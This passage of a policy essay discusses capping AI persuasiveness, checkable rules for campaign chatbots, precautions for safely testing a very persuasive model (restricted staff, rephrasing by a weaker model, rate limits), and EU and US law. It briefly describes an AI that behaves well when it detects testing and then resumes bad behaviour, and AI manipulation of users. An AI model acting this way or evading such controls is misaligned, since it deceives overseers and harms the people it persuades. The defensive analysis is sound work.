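
A cap relative to human persuaders may also keep rising if those humans start using AI. Suppose an AI may be at most 1.5 times as persuasive as skilled humans, who move people 8 points, so the cap is 12 points. If the humans start using an AI that just meets the cap, they may also reach 12 points, and a new measurement would raise the cap to 18, then the next to 27. A rule that AI may be no more persuasive than people would fail even sooner, since a person who copies out an AI's messages is about as persuasive as the AI.

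The regulator could test persuaders who have no access to AI during the conversation, but they might still have learned from it beforehand. Eight hours of coaching with an AI didn't clearly make elite debaters more persuasive, but a career spent working with AI might.

A ratio is also harder to estimate than a fixed number, because the human effect is uncertain too. With 1,000 people each in the AI, human and control groups, the standard error of the comparison is

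16 × √((1 + 1.5² + 0.5²)/1000) ≈ 0.95 points.

If the humans scored 8, the AI would need to score below about 10.4 to pass the strict rule, compared with 10.8 under a fixed cap of 12. This calculation leaves out differences between individual human persuaders, which would widen the margin further.

It seems better to measure unaided humans once, convert the result to points and write that number into the law. The number would need review every few years, because audiences change. If people became warier of everyone, a 12-point cap would allow AI systems that were far more persuasive than any human. But legislators would have to change the cap openly, and it would not drift upwards just because more people used AI.

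### Limits that an inspector can check directly

Other rules, such as a requirement that every claim have a supporting source, can be enforced without measuring anyone's opinions. An inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds a source for each can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the system's claims lack one. This takes far less work than an experiment with thousands of people, but a system that follows such rules can still be very persuasive.

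Limits on message length and speed have the best evidence, since holding an AI to human length and speed removed its lead over coached debaters. But these limits would make a general assistant tedious to use. At the debaters' pace, a 600-word explanation of a tenant's rights would take about 18 minutes. Such limits make more sense for chatbots deployed to persuade people.

Disclosure burdens honest users least. In the earlier experiments, a chatbot was less persuasive when a notice told people it was trying to persuade them, but not when people believed it was an AI. A disclosure rule should therefore require chatbots to state their purpose and who is paying for them. Such a rule would also make an honest public health campaign somewhat less effective.

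Finnveden thinks it is plausibly good if a citation rule for paid political content makes it hard to build an engaging campaign chatbot. The rule would also burden campaigns that rely on first-hand accounts, such as tenants' descriptions of conditions in their own building, because there may be no published source to cite.

He also proposes consistency across audiences, which an inspector could check by asking the same questions from accounts with different profiles. In the Forethought essay, Finnveden applies the idea to AI more generally and suggests a law against systems that systematically make directly contradictory statements to different people or in different contexts. If the law covered everything a chatbot writes, it would hurt a student who wants to practise debating against both sides. It would work better if it covered only claims the system presents as true. Even then, a campaign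 could tell pensioners about its pension policy and students about its housing policy without breaking the law.

Finnveden would also restrict or ban payments from one organisation to another to change what the recipient's chatbot says. Inspectors would look for violations in contracts and financial records instead of transcripts. A ban might remove advertising money that keeps some chatbots free, and it could stop a charity from paying to have its helpline shown to people in distress. It would not stop a chatbot's owner from slanting the answers for its own reasons.

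He is more cautious about laws against false statements. He thinks a ban on blatant falsehoods could be good if the threshold were high and the judges were reasonable, but very bad if it became a political weapon.

Finnveden suggests testing whether a rule makes it harder to instil false beliefs, and also how much less useful it makes an AI for honest purposes. The instruction to be accurate did well on both tests in the conspiracy experiments. A rule that weakened true and false arguments equally would be much harder to justify.

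### Testing a very strong persuader safely

An opinion-shift experiment exposes people to the system it tests. That is acceptable for a chatbot that shifts opinions by 10 points, but could be dangerous for one far more persuasive than any human. AI safety researchers have therefore discussed precautions a developer could take before anyone else talks to a new model.

One safeguard is to let only a few designated employees talk to the model. They would have no power to change its code or anyone's access to it, so persuading them would achieve less. They would work in pairs, with partners from different backgrounds, and one might have to approve each reply before the other could read it. The model would keep no memory of who they were. The company would screen them regularly and never move them to jobs with more control over the model.

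As another precaution, a weaker model could rephrase every reply, which might remove wording chosen for its psychological effect. It could also rephrase the employee's messages, so that the strong model learns less about the employee. Conversations would start with text only and might be limited to one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour. The strictest version would let the model produce only proofs, code and scientific text.

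These measures would have few drawbacks for a developer during early testing, but many more for ordinary users. Rephrasing can introduce errors into medical or legal advice. A text-only rule would exclude some people who rely on speech, and a rule that allowed only proofs and code would end most uses of a chatbot. Rephrasing also leaves the argument intact, so it may do little against a system that persuades people with large numbers of facts.

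Testing the precautions properly requires a system strong enough to need them. A substitute is to train a strong model to steer a weaker one towards chosen conclusions, then see which precautions stop it. The strong model might succeed with odd strings of text that would have no effect on a person, so the results may not apply to people.

Developers can begin with very small experiments. Fewer than ten people per group would be enough to detect a 30-point effect, so developers don't need to expose a thousand people to find out that a system is extremely persuasive. Participants should talk about harmless topics and hear the other side soon afterwards.

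### The law in the European Union

No law in the EU or the United States appears to set a numerical cap on persuasive force. The closest European rule is the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, in Article 5(1)(a). It applies only if all four of these conditions hold, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025:

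1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

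The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The Commission tells authorities to judge each case by the severity and scale of the harm, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are. The Commission mainly means physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Encouraging someone to kill themselves would qualify, but causing minor bruises generally would not. The harm done by a chatbot that led millions of people to a mistaken moral view would be hard to fit into this list, although the Commission accepts that wider harm to society can add to the other kinds.

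A persuasion score could not settle a case under Article 5. If a test shows that a chatbot moves people 12 points, the score doesn't show which techniques the chatbot used, so it can't establish the second condition. For the third, authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. The Commission borrows this approach from consumer law, where it is explicitly not a statistical test, and nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people were affected. A large measured effect would be useful evidence, but the authority could act without one.

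Researchers can't test the fourth condition directly because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing participants real harm would be unethical. Their experiments instead measured outcomes that fall short of the Act's standard. An authority has to infer what harm the system might do to someone's savings from how participants staked a small bonus on an imaginary fund.

The ban covers a system that learned during training to manipulate people, even if nobody intended this. One of the Commission's examples of deception is an AI that recognises when it is being tested, behaves well, and resumes its bad behaviour afterwards. Even then, the ban applies only if the system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

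The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims and based on relevant, accurate information. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions, so developers can study manipulative techniques in a laboratory.

The Code of Practice comes closer to a cap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies that sign the code must always assess. For each risk, a company must define measurable levels based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must not release a model if it judges the risk unacceptable. But the company chooses the levels itself, and the code prescribes no unit or number for persuasion. The full results go to the Commission's AI Office,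 while the public may see only a summary, so a company whose public reports omit persuasion may have told the AI Office more about it.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on manipulation has barely begun. The ban took effect in February 2025, but authorities could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), the Commission found little practical experience by which to judge the bans, and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce them. The Commission also considered a suggestion to ban AI-generated personas for political messaging but concluded that the practice didn't meet the threshold. It plans to monitor AI companions.

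According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now enforces the AI Act for chatbots made by the same company as the underlying model and for AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most other systems. Chatbots must now tell users that they are AI, but the Commission mentions no duty to disclose attempts to persuade in its description of this rule.

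A company that breaks the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can also demand access to those models to evaluate them, which a regulator would need to run its own persuasion tests. By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a penalty for AI manipulation under Article 5.

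### Constitutional limits in the United States

American legislators would have much less freedom to set a cap, because the First Amendment protects speech partly for its power to persuade. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. The Court wrote that a state may not silence speech or burden the speakers because it finds the speech too persuasive, and a cap on persuasive force would do almost exactly that.

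Courts probably wouldn't consider a cap content-neutral, even though it applies to every viewpoint. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court held that listeners' reactions are not a content-neutral basis for regulating speech, and a persuasion score measures listeners' reactions. Courts would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The government would also have difficulty defending a cap as a way to give weaker speakers a fair chance, because the Court rejected that reason for limiting campaign spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976).

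Some of the directly checkable rules are more likely to survive in court. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for political advertising in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). A limit on message length and speed might survive if it applied to messages on any subject, much as the Court allowed New York to control the volume of concerts in Central Park in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). A limit on political messages alone would be harder to defend, although those are the messages where it would burden honest users least. A rule requiring citations would also be hard to defend, since even false political statements generally have some protection. Governments have more power over commercial advertising, where they can ban misleading claims.

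Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. Even if other courts go further and rule that chatbot output is unprotected, a campaign that uses a chatbot to spread its message could claim to be the speaker, and users could claim a right to receive the output.

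The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so developers could adopt a cap themselves. A federal agency could probably write one into its contracts for AI systems that advise officials, as long as it didn't use the contract to control what the supplier's other products tell the public. Such contracts could cover some of the systems for which a cap matters most, those that advise on irreversible decisions.
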